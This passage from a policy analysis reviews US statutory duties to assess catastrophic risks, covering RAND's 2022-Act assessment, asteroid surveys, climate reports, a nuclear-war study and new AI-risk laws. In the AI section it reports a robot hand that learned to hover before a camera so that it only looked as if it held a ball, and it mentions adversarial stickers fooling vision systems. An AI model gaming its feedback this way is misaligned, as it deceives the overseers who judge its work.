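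**Severe pandemics.** The researchers expect natural outbreaks to become more common as people travel more and encounter new pathogens. Biotechnology also makes it easier to create a dangerous organism. Better vaccines, detection and treatment reduce the risk, so the researchers are less sure how much it is rising overall.

### Probabilities over 30 years

Supereruptions show how an analyst can meet the Act's demand for a 30-year estimate when the evidence allows it. Suppose the annual probability is 6.7 in 100,000 and that each year is independent of the last. The chance of at least one eruption in 30 years is

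1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰ ≈ 0.0020,

or about 0.2 percent. Multiplying the annual figure by 30 gives almost the same answer because the probability is so small.

Even this estimate depends on incomplete records, because erosion and burial destroy volcanic deposits and geologists have to estimate how many eruptions they have missed. One study of the rock record put the average interval between eruptions as high as 714,000 years, which would make the 30-year chance about 0.004 percent. A later study that corrected for missing deposits put it at 17,000 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years, or a 30-year chance between about 0.06 and 0.6 percent. A separate estimate, based on layers of volcanic sulphur in ice from Greenland and Antarctica, is 14,300 years. The agreement between the two recent estimates is the main reason for using a figure of around 15,000 years.

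Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to derive a rate. The closest substitute in the study is a survey in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Treating that estimate as a 30-year probability and combining it with the supereruption figure gives a total of about 5.2 percent, almost all of it from the survey. That total is roughly 26 times the figure for supereruptions alone.

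Willis and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they decided not to centre their work on probabilities. They distinguish uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty about things nobody can know, such as the true probability of a nuclear war. They call the first kind "aleatory" and the second "epistemic", which is confusing because statisticians normally use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce and "aleatory" for the randomness that would remain. The distinction is still useful. More ice cores might narrow the estimate for supereruptions, while another survey about nuclear war might only show that experts still disagree.

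They instead traced how a disaster could unfold, which avoids that problem. For a nuclear war that begins with a false warning, an analyst can examine the sensor, the software, the official who receives the warning and the time available for a decision. Each is a possible place to intervene, and officials can test their plans against the sequence without agreeing on its probability.

This is a sensible way to study such different hazards, but it doesn't fully meet the statutory requirement. The researchers' objection to comparing unlike hazards by number is weak here, because the Act requires a total, not a ranking. They also committed to giving estimates only where feasible and credible, but the U.S. Code does not extend that exception to the total.

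RAND's concern about thin evidence is stronger, and the calculation for AI supports it. But the department could still have published a total with a wide range and separated measurement from opinion. That total would be of limited use for setting budgets, but it would show Congress how much of the result depends on judgment. RAND's decision was reasonable for a research study, but a Secretary who submitted that study alone would fail to address the first of the nine required matters.

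### The finding on artificial intelligence

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, and they compare this effect to pouring gas on a fire. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, which harms people directly, an AI system has a physical effect only if people act on its output or connect it to something.

AI can increase a risk in two ways. Someone may use it deliberately to cause a disaster, or a system with influence over something important may pursue the wrong goal or malfunction. The assessment's example of a wrong goal is a robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball. A human watching through a camera rewarded the hand for apparent success, and it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. Other failures occur when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data, or when an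 attacker manipulates its input. In one experiment, stickers on a stop sign prevented a vehicle's vision system from recognising the sign. Such faults may be hard to detect because developers often can't explain how a system reached its answer, and retraining may hide a fault without removing it.

The researchers then apply this reasoning to the other hazards. They think it least likely that a badly designed AI system would itself set off a nuclear weapon. They are more concerned that a system could wrongly report an incoming attack and lead a human to retaliate, or that a government could start a war because it trusted AI to find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons. In biology, AI could help a terrorist design a dangerous molecule, but the terrorist would still need the equipment and skill to make it. AI could also destabilise financial markets, elections or power grids, but it could help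 develop vaccines, track asteroids and reduce environmental damage.

Their main conclusion is that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that these effects would lead to a global catastrophic risk within the study's time frame. They also find no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity in the next 30 years, and consider the likelihood over a century unknowable. They describe hypotheses about how a takeover would cause a catastrophe as philosophical thought exercises.

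This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers say the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain, meaning analysts don't know or can't agree on which model or probability distribution to use. Under those conditions, a lack of evidence is a weak reason to think the risk is low. To support their statement about a takeover within 30 years, they cite two works, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether large models really acquire abilities suddenly. Neither subject settles whether people could lose control of a capable system. In the same chapter, they judge AI about as likely as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, a likelihood they describe as already high, which is hard to reconcile with the general conclusion.

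In 2016 and 2022, the median machine-learning researcher surveyed gave a 5 percent probability that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. In a similar survey in 2019, the figure was 2 percent. None of the three questions was limited to 30 years, so the answers can't provide the estimate that Congress requested. Willis and colleagues present the survey results as a record of opinion and a reason for more research.

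Several parts of the chapter are out of date. It describes existing systems as "narrow AI" that works within a single cognitive domain, such as classifying images. That description was already awkward in 2024, because the chapter also discusses large models that can perform many tasks without specific training, and it doesn't fit the general-purpose systems now in use. Many of the examples involve chatbots, including one that invented court cases for a lawyer. Companies now also sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so researchers can study failures of control in systems that people use. Such failures make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a purely philosophical problem, though they don't show that AI could take over the world.

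The policy discussion is also out of date. The chapter presents President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step toward safety standards, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It also calls the European Union's AI Act a proposal, although the law had entered into force before RAND published the study. The account of how AI could worsen nuclear or biological risks is less dated, since it depends less on the abilities of particular models.

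This ageing is more serious because the Act does not require another report until 23 December 2033, ten years after the first deadline. Unless the Secretary chooses to update the assessment or Congress changes the interval, legislators may get no new official account of AI under this law before then. A ten-year-old estimate of asteroid impacts would still be useful, but the literature search behind the AI chapter was out of date within a year or two.

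### The annex, the exercise and the final report

The assessment is only the first of the Act's duties. The table lists them all with their deadlines.

| Duty | Responsible official | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment report | Secretary of Homeland Security | 23 December 2023 |
| Emergency annex | Secretary, with FEMA and other departments | None |
| National exercise | FEMA Administrator | One year after the addition of the annex |
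| Recommendations on readiness and legal powers | Secretary, with FEMA and other departments | None |
| Report on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary, with FEMA | One year after the exercise |
| Second assessment report | Secretary | 23 December 2033 |

If the department had added the annex on 31 October 2024, when RAND's newsletter announced the study, the exercise would have been due by 31 October 2025. If the exercise had taken place on that day, the final report would have been due by 31 October 2026. Without an annex, neither deadline in the U.S. Code starts to run. The Secretary may also include the recommendations in the final report, so a delay in writing the annex can delay them too.

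The wording leaves some doubt about when the first year begins. The Secretary must supplement *each* operational plan, but the exercise is due one year after the addition of "the annex". If the department supplemented one plan in March and another in October, FEMA could argue that the year started in October, while someone who wanted faster action could argue for March.

Willis and colleagues describe their assessment as a foundation for meeting the Act's other requirements, which suggests that the annex was still unfinished when they wrote. It is unclear whether the department has completed one since. Its operational plans already include annexes for particular hazards, but an annex satisfies the Act only if it contains a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs under the severe conditions that Congress specified.

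The same problem arises with exercises. A large national exercise in 2024 or 2026, such as one for a hurricane or a cyberattack, would satisfy the duty only if FEMA used it to test this strategy, which it couldn't do if the strategy did not yet exist.

RAND's advice on planning also only partly fits the annex. RAND recommends developing plans where the evidence is adequate, and suggests the government could begin with small asteroids, the local effects of volcanic eruptions and natural disasters that climate change makes worse. It considers response and recovery planning inapplicable to AI because how AI could cause a catastrophe is so uncertain.

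But the annex is meant to work whatever the cause, and the AI chapter describes how an attack on AI systems could cause widespread power failures that affect hospitals. Planners could prepare to distribute food and restore communications without deciding whether an AI error, a foreign attack or a solar storm caused the failure. Elsewhere the researchers note that stronger civil defence and government capacity would help with many, and possibly all, of the hazards. Their uncertainty about AI is therefore a poor reason to delay the annex.

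### Changes at FEMA and USAID

The Act has become harder to apply as written because the Trump administration has dismantled the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. The U.S. Code lists the USAID Administrator among the officials whose senior designees must take part in the assessment, and the Secretary must work with the same group on the annex.

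The loss of USAID doesn't remove the Secretary's duty to report. The State Department is also on the list, and the Secretary can invite former USAID staff or other experts as additional stakeholders. The loss may matter more in practice than in law, because the annex must include partnerships with allied countries for relief goods and services, and USAID had long experience of organising relief abroad.

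FEMA matters more to the Act, since its Administrator coordinates the assessment with the Secretary and must lead the exercise. An internal reorganisation or staff cuts would not change those duties, although a smaller agency might struggle to perform them. The proposed FEMA Act would take the agency out of the Department of Homeland Security and make it independent. The Secretary would then have to coordinate the report to Congress with an agency outside the department, and the 2022 Act gives the Secretary no power to make that agency help. Congress could avoid this problem by transferring the reporting duty to FEMA, and could set a deadline for the annex in the same bill.

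## US duties to assess a single hazard: asteroids, climate change and nuclear war

Earlier laws required assessments of three of the six hazards named in the 2022 Act. A 2005 law gave NASA a numerical target for finding dangerous asteroids, and a 1990 law requires a report on global environmental change at least every four years. In 2021 Congress ordered the National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, to carry out a one-off study of the environmental effects of nuclear war.

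Outsiders can check whether officials have met some of these duties more easily than others. Astronomers can express the progress of the asteroid survey as a percentage. A climate report has a due date, but meeting it doesn't show that the report is good. The nuclear study also had a due date, but nobody can test its conclusions against a real war.

### The target for finding asteroids

The asteroid duty began as a separate bill, which the House Committee on Science sent to the full House on 27 June 2005 with a report, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005). Congress enacted the duty on 30 December as one section of a wider NASA authorization, and the 2022 Act later took a similar route.

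The text, now a note in Title 51 of the U.S. Code, provides that NASA's Administrator "shall plan, develop, and implement" a survey of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's average distance from the Sun. NASA must detect, track and catalogue those covered by the survey and study their physical characteristics. The survey's "goal" under the law is to complete 90 percent of the catalogue within 15 years, by 30 December 2020.

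The statute requires NASA to run the survey but sets 90 percent only as a goal, so the agency could argue that it obeyed the law even though it fell short. The goal is more useful for measuring progress than for holding NASA to a result.

The law measures the completeness of the asteroid catalogue against a statistical prediction of the total population, because undetected asteroids cannot be counted. The percentage can therefore change without any new discoveries. A catalogue of 12,000 asteroids would be 48 percent complete if the predicted total were 25,000, and 60 percent complete if astronomers lowered the prediction to 20,000.

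Congress found in August 2022 that the survey had missed its goal of finding 90 percent of the objects by 2020, but the finding in the U.S. Code doesn't give the percentage found. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* estimates that there are about 25,000 objects and reports that astronomers have found fewer than half. On that estimate, the share found by the 2020 deadline must also have been below half, since the catalogue has grown since then. Reaching 90 percent would require finding about 22,500 objects, at least 10,000 more than astronomers have now.

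The shortfall was predictable. A National Research Council panel led by the astrophysicist Irwin Shapiro reviewed NASA's progress before the deadline. Universe Today's *NASA Doesn't Receive Enough Money for Mandated Asteroid Search* reported that the administration had not requested, and Congress had not appropriated, any new money for the target, and that NASA could not meet it from its existing budget.

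Congress has twice required reports on what the survey of near-Earth objects would need. The 2005 law gave NASA one year to compare ways of carrying out the survey, recommend one and propose a budget. It also required an analysis of ways to divert an object heading for the Earth. In 2017 Congress required another recommendation and budget, this time from NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy together. It also told NASA to assess what it would take to speed up the survey and extend it to smaller objects. Legislators could learn the survey's cost from these reports, but nothing in the law obliged them to fund it.

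**The NEO Surveyor telescope.** In 2022 Congress required NASA to keep developing NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for this search, on a schedule to be ready for launch by 30 March 2026 "or the earliest practicable date". Congress also gave its non-binding opinion that NASA should not delay the telescope because of cost overruns on other planetary missions.

The telescope had not launched by the March date, but the alternative wording probably means that NASA broke no rule. Global Science's *Un nuovo 'investigatore' di asteroidi*, an Italian article, says the telescope is still being assembled and tested and will launch no earlier than September 2027. A photograph that NASA (2026) released on 26 October shows a technician inspecting the telescope's sunshade.

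Most ground-based telescopes detect sunlight reflected by asteroids, so they easily miss dark objects. They also have difficulty observing the sky near the Sun. With reflected light alone, a small bright asteroid can look much like a large dark one. NEO Surveyor will detect the heat that asteroids give off in two infrared bands, which astronomers can use to work out an object's temperature and then its size. The size estimate helps them judge whether the object meets the statutory threshold, which is a diameter.

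The telescope should scan the sky for at least five years, so a launch in September 2027 would take the survey to at least late 2032, about 12 years past the deadline. To reach the target by then, the telescope and ground-based surveys would together have to find 10,000 more objects in five years, or 2,000 a year. That is more than three times the average rate since the 2005 law, which would be fewer than 620 a year even if astronomers had found every object in the present catalogue since then.

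The target is based on the number of objects found, not the risk they pose. An undiscovered asteroid 3,000 metres across lowers the percentage found by as much as one 140 metres across, although the larger could threaten human survival and the smaller would devastate a region. Astronomers have found a greater share of the objects more than a kilometre across, because they are easier to see. Cataloguing them may therefore have removed much more of the global risk than the overall percentage suggests. Objects only 30 metres across can destroy a city but don't count towards the target.

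Even so, the number made the failure very hard to dispute. Congress listed the missed goal among its reasons for the 2022 provisions, which also require NASA to report every year until the catalogue is 90 percent complete. This is a sensible way to end a reporting duty, because the reports continue until the job is done instead of stopping on an arbitrary date.

For asteroids, Congress also went further towards requiring action than it did in the 2022 Act. In 2008 it gave the White House science office two years to write a policy for warning emergency agencies of an impact and to recommend which agency should lead a mission to deflect an object. The 2022 provisions require NASA to keep a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, whose tasks include issuing warnings and investigating ways to deflect objects.

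### The four-yearly climate assessment

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 covers more than climate, although it is usually known as a climate law. The text reprinted in the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017) defines "global change" as changes in the global environment that "may alter the capacity of the Earth to sustain life", including changes to oceans, land productivity and ecosystems as well as to the climate. This definition is close to the idea of global catastrophic risk, a term Congress defined 32 years later.

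The U.S. Code requires an interagency council, working through a committee, to "prepare and submit" an assessment to the President and Congress "not less frequently than every 4 years". The Act also requires a research plan, which the government must revise every three years.

The U.S. Global Change Research Program, which coordinates the federal agencies involved, produces the National Climate Assessment. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the assessment as an evaluation of climate risks and impacts in the United States. The published series is therefore narrower than the Act's definition, and it is not the most natural place to look for the probability of a worldwide collapse in food production.

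The government delivered the first assessment in November 2000, six years late if the four-year period began when the Act became law in November 1990. The government did not keep to the four-year schedule in the law, although the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026) describes the reports as having appeared every four years since 1990. The fifth assessment came out in 2023, so the average gap between numbered editions was almost six years. This average is only a rough guide to compliance, because the government could also have submitted documents outside the numbered series.

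The next climate assessment was due in November 2004 and a revised research plan in July 2006, according to the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. Neither appeared. The Center for Biological Diversity, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sued in 2006 (Climate Litigation Database, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*). The defendants included William Brennan, acting director of the federal climate science programme, and John Marburger, head of the White House science office.

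The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that the officials had violated the Act and to order them to produce both documents. The government argued that it had discretion over when to produce them. Judge Saundra Armstrong rejected this argument on 21 August 2007 and ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial. According to her opinion in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*, the assessment was by then more than two and a half years late. She held that the three-year and four-year intervals were mandatory and ordered the research plan by 1 March 2008 and the assessment by 31 May 2008 (JURIST 2007).

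The fixed interval made the violation in this case easy to prove. Once the judge had decided that the schedule was binding, the plaintiffs had to show little more than that the report was late. They did not have to prove that the government had misjudged climate change, or that a better report would have changed any policy. A similar suit over asteroids would have been harder to win in 2021, because NASA was running a survey and had missed a goal rather than a binding deadline.

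A deadline is much less useful against officials who deliver a report and then ignore it, because the law requires them to submit an assessment but not to use it. Climate Science Watch, a committed opponent of the administration, accused it of suppressing official use of the 2000 assessment and closing down the process that had connected scientists with policymakers.

The Trump administration exposed another weakness on 28 April 2025, when it dismissed the more than 400 experts preparing the sixth assessment, just as work on the report was getting under way. It told them by email that the report's scope was being re-evaluated and gave no timetable for bringing anyone back, according to AFP's *US climate assessment thrown into doubt as Trump dismisses authors* (2025). Earlier that month, the administration had carried out mass firings at the Global Change Research Program.

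The dismissals did not in themselves break the four-year rule. The fifth assessment came out in 2023, so the sixth is not due until 2027. But at the end of October 2026, the government may not have had enough time left to do the job well. Fourteen federal agencies and hundreds of scientists produced the fifth assessment, which then went through public comment and review by the National Academies. Judge Armstrong's order allowed about nine months for an overdue assessment, which is enough time to write one but not to repeat that process.

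A recurring deadline helps ensure that a report is produced but does less to protect its quality. Officials can dismiss the authors, narrow the scope or appoint replacements who share their views, and opponents who rely only on the deadline must wait until it passes. The Act would have offered more protection if it had also required, for example, an independent review or an early public draft.

In September 2026 the White House also proposed to amend the existing fifth National Climate Assessment. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Global Change Research Program had published an "amendment and clarification" about the scenarios with the highest emissions, especially RCP8.5. This scenario assumes heavy use of coal, oil and gas and very little climate policy, and leads to warming of at least 4°C above pre-industrial levels. The proposal describes RCP8.5 and its equivalents as irrelevant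 to policy and would keep them out of authoritative federal work.

The administration's criticism of the scenario has merit. Climate scientists had already concluded that recent trends in renewable energy, policy and emissions made it implausible, and they planned to drop it from the next international report. Revising a finished report is much harder to defend. Carlos Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the change, called the revision unprecedented and objected that nobody had consulted the report's authors. Corrections ordinarily go in the next edition, but the administration had dismissed that edition's authors.

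Excluding the highest scenarios altogether would also be a problem for anyone assessing catastrophic risk. Planners use these scenarios to see what a very bad outcome would involve, not as forecasts. RAND puts the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1 percent, which is low but far from negligible for an event of that size. Lower emissions could also cause that much warming if the climate is more sensitive to them than scientists expect.

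Some of the dismissed scientists continued their work without the government. In October 2026, a group of 175 published the first paper of what they call the U.S. Climate Collection, according to Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026), which drew on other outlets' reporting. The paper appeared in two scientific journals and reviewed what researchers had learned since 2023, including how hazards such as extreme heat and wildfire smoke combine.

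The paper keeps some of the knowledge current, but it can't fulfill the statutory duty. Only the government can do that, by submitting an assessment to the President and Congress. UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*, which relays a *Rolling Stone* article, also says that the collection does not replace the federal report.

### An outside study of nuclear war

For nuclear war, Congress sought an assessment at least partly independent of the executive branch. Section 3171 of the U.S. Congress' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) required the Administrator for Nuclear Security to seek an agreement with the National Academies for a study. The Administrator runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

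This requirement followed one in the previous year's defense act for a study of whether analysts could apply a risk assessment framework to nuclear terrorism and nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Mandates Studies on Nuclear War* (2021) describes the earlier one as less ambitious.

The 2021 provision set four tasks:

1. Evaluate the atmospheric effects, apart from fallout, of plausible nuclear wars, from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers.
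2. Examine how those effects depend on the number and type of weapons, the targets, the timing of the explosions and the state of the atmosphere.
3. Assess current models of the fires, gases, radioactive material and soot, and of the consequences for weather, ozone, farming and ecosystems.
4. Identify what the models can and can't do, with the uncertainties, the main gaps in data and recommendations for improvement.

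The nuclear study provision is better drafted than the 2022 Act in two respects. It says the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence "shall provide" the information the study needs, whereas under the 2022 Act the Secretary of Homeland Security can only ask other departments for information. The nuclear report also had to be unclassified, with any secret material in an annex. Negotiators removed that requirement from the 2022 Act.

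The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* was due within 18 months, by 1 July 2022, but came out on 25 June 2025, almost three years late.

#### How the committee worked

A committee of 15 carried out the study in two phases, without running its own models. First, the members with security clearances used classified information to evaluate computer models of what nuclear explosions and the resulting fires would release into the air. The committee then reviewed the unclassified science on what might follow the explosions, from fires to effects on society.

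The committee constructed four scenarios for other researchers to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest represents a strategic war between major powers. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and some assumed a country would fire everything it had. The committee thought a country would more likely fire about half, since it would probably hold weapons back to deter others.

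The table follows the chain from the explosions to their effects on people, with some of the gaps that the committee identified.

| Step | What could happen | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of weapons | Warheads explode over cities or other targets | Governments' choices about numbers, targets and timing |
| Fires | Heat and blast ignite buildings and vegetation | Little data on what would burn in modern cities; unclear effects of rubble and firefighting |
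| Smoke | Fires lift soot and gases into the atmosphere | Height of the smoke; how much soot rain would remove |
| Climate | Soot blocks sunlight, cools the surface and damages the ozone layer | Properties of the soot; reliance on a single model for the oceans |
| Ecosystems and farming | Cold, darkness and changes in rainfall reduce plant growth | Few models of sudden cooling |
| Society | Hunger, disease, displacement and failures of trade | Human behaviour and links between systems |

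The effect on climate depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain and other processes clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. The land would then cool rapidly and rainfall patterns would change within about two weeks. The oceans would respond more slowly, and their temperatures might not recover for decades after the smoke had gone. In the worst cases, the light available to marine plants would fall by up to half.

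Errors accumulate along the chain. A simplified formula for the soot that reaches the stratosphere shows why:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel × share lifted high enough

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five factors could be half or double its best estimate. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Some errors would normally offset others. If the factor of two represents one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the result is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. Estimating the cooling, the lost harvests and the deaths would add further uncertainty.

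#### How far the report answered Congress

The committee concluded that these uncertainties, and the lack of data and tested models, make it impossible to predict precisely how a particular war would affect the environment or society. Scientists understand the climate system fairly well, but they know much less about the fires that would precede the climate effects and the social effects that would follow. The National Academies call it a paradox that policymakers most need answers where the uncertainty is greatest. These gaps in knowledge also help explain why RAND rated the evidence on the indirect effects of nuclear war as weaker than the evidence on the direct effects.

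The report is strongest on the fourth task set by the statute. It identifies gaps at every step and recommends model comparison projects, in which research teams run their models on the same inputs to see where and why the results diverge. Climate scientists have used this method for years. The committee also recommends that the National Nuclear Security Administration convene experts to write a fuller set of war scenarios.

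The report gave Congress much less on the first task. It describes plausible wars and possible effects but does not connect them, so a legislator can't learn from it whether a war with 150 warheads would probably cause a global famine, or how much worse 2,000 would be. The committee also leaves out radiation, although the third task mentions models of radioactive material. The statute may partly explain the omission, because Congress limited the main evaluation to effects other than fallout.

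The committee did not rank its recommendations either, citing the breadth of the subject and the number of agencies involved. This is understandable in a scientific review, but it gives an official with a small budget little help in deciding what to fund first. The report does identify fires and human behaviour as areas of relatively large uncertainty.

#### The dispute over nuclear winter

The caution also has a history in a division among scientists, which *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces back to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would cause severe cooling, sometimes called nuclear winter, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Both sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree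 about how much soot a nuclear war would put there.

Ross attributes much of the division to institutional interests. The threat of a first strike is less credible if even a successful one would ruin the attacker's own harvests, a conclusion unwelcome to organisations that build the weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the Academies' study.

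This is a reason to look closely at the report, but it is weak evidence that the sponsor shaped it. The committee included one scientist from Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, alongside many from universities, and independent reviewers read the draft. Ross himself accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. Knowing an institution's motives also doesn't show how high smoke would rise. More practically, Ross complains that the weapons laboratories have the most resources but do not collaborate with civilian researchers. The proposed model comparisons could help change that if both groups took part.

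The committee may have been too wary of extremes. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch, the committee urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". A government assessing catastrophic risk needs to know about the worst war that today's arsenals would allow, although it is sensible to drop wars that would need more warheads than exist. The National Academies acknowledge that the number of detonations in each scenario could be considerably higher or lower. Ross cites research which found that a war between the United States and Russia could cause cooling as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age, even after the cuts to nuclear arsenals since the 1980s.

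The one-off study that Congress ordered carefully set out what scientists don't know, and was written by people outside the government with access to some classified information. But Section 3171 does not require anyone to fill the gaps they found. The National Nuclear Security Administration does not have to reply to the recommendations or pay for the modelling, and no second report is due. Congress could return in 2017 and 2022 to an asteroid target that NASA had not met, but the nuclear provision leaves no unmet requirement to revisit. The next major study will probably come from a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war, which should publish its report in 2027.

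## Duties to assess AI risk in US federal and state law

The 2022 Act covers AI only through the words "emerging technologies", and its next report isn't due until December 2033. Congress, California and New York have since passed laws that explicitly cover AI. Some of their duties fall on officials, as in the 2022 Act, and others on frontier developers. The table separates the two and shows which measures are law.

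| Measure | Status | Duty on officials | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization for fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Law | Study advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027 | None |
| Defense authorization for fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Law | Assess the Pentagon's own major AI systems by 1 January 2028 | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Proposal in a Senate committee | Test advanced models and send Congress a plan, with yearly updates | Take part in testing and hand over code, data and models on request |
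| House defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Proposal; passed the House only | Track AI incidents in the Department of Defense | Depends on the final text |
| California SB 896 | Law | Analyse threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure | None |
| California SB 53 | Law | Report on safety incidents every year from 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents and send in risk summaries |
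| New York RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | Report every year on developers | Publish safety plans and report incidents |

### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress again used the annual defense bill for fiscal 2026. Section 1535, enacted on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier version of the provision called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Negotiators removed the term from the committee's name but kept it in the committee's tasks.

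The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the AI Futures Steering Committee. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists eleven other members, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. All thirteen work in the defense establishment. The Secretary may add people from defense "innovation centers", but the law reserves no seat for the Department of Energy, Homeland Security or an outside scientist.

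The committee has six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
2. Forecast the development of technologies that could lead to AGI, from current models and AI agents to new chips and the infrastructure they need.
3. Assess how adversaries of the United States might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
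4. Analyse how advanced AI in military networks could affect future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting AI, with ethical and technical limits, ways for humans to override a system, and an estimate of the money and staff required.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

Section 1535 doesn't define AGI, so the committee can choose its own definition. A demanding definition would move the predicted arrival of AGI later and make the forecast look less urgent.

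The six tasks cover what the department might do with AI and what an enemy might do with it, but together they are not an assessment of catastrophic risk from AI. They address loss of control mainly in the fifth task, which concerns the ability of humans to override a military system. If an American company lost control of a model it had never sold to the armed forces, this would fall outside the committee's remit unless it affected military plans. The committee also doesn't have to estimate how likely any disaster is.

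Section 1535 has a stronger publication requirement than the 2022 Act. The Deputy Secretary must send the congressional defense committees an unclassified report by 31 January 2027, with a classified annex if necessary, and make the unclassified part public. But the section requires only one report and expires on 31 December 2027.

The law requires little of the committee beyond the report. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the committee must meet at least every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They add that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and they worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates who can write an acceptable report but can't settle disagreements about policy. By 30 June 2026 they had found no public sign that the department had set up the committee. The law doesn't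 require the department to announce the committee, so the department may still have met the April deadline. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Secretary in March to request a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days.

The department also buys the technology it has to assess. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave him 120 days to revise procurement so that the department could adopt the most advanced models quickly. A steering committee of his subordinates could still recommend caution, but it would have to disagree with its own leadership to do so.

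**Assessing the department's own systems.** Section 1533 of the same law covers AI that the armed forces already use. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes a team under the chief AI officer that must finish its assessment method by June 2027, assess the department's major AI systems by 1 January 2028, and then brief Congress. The assessment deadline is more than two years after enactment, which is a long time when companies release several new models a year.

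A "major" system is one with at least 500 users in the department each year. The definition also excludes systems that the department uses only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that the most powerful systems may well have few users. The mandatory assessment would cover a chatbot that helps 500 clerks fill in forms but not an experimental model that plans cyberattacks for 40 specialists. Counting users keeps the workload manageable but is a poor guide to how much damage a system could do.

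### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) have proposed something much closer to an AI counterpart of the 2022 Act. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models and report to Congress on risks that include "existential threats to humanity". They introduced it as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), showed no later action as of June 2026.

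The bill first sets out duties for developers, meaning anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system for commercial use that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer would have to take part in the testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, design details and weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

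The duty to cooperate covers companies that are taking steps to begin a training run, so officials could ask about a model before it exists. A developer must take part in the tests and supply what the department requests, but it doesn't have to pass, and it can lawfully release a model with alarming results. The sponsors wrote a law for gathering information and left the decision on licensing for later.

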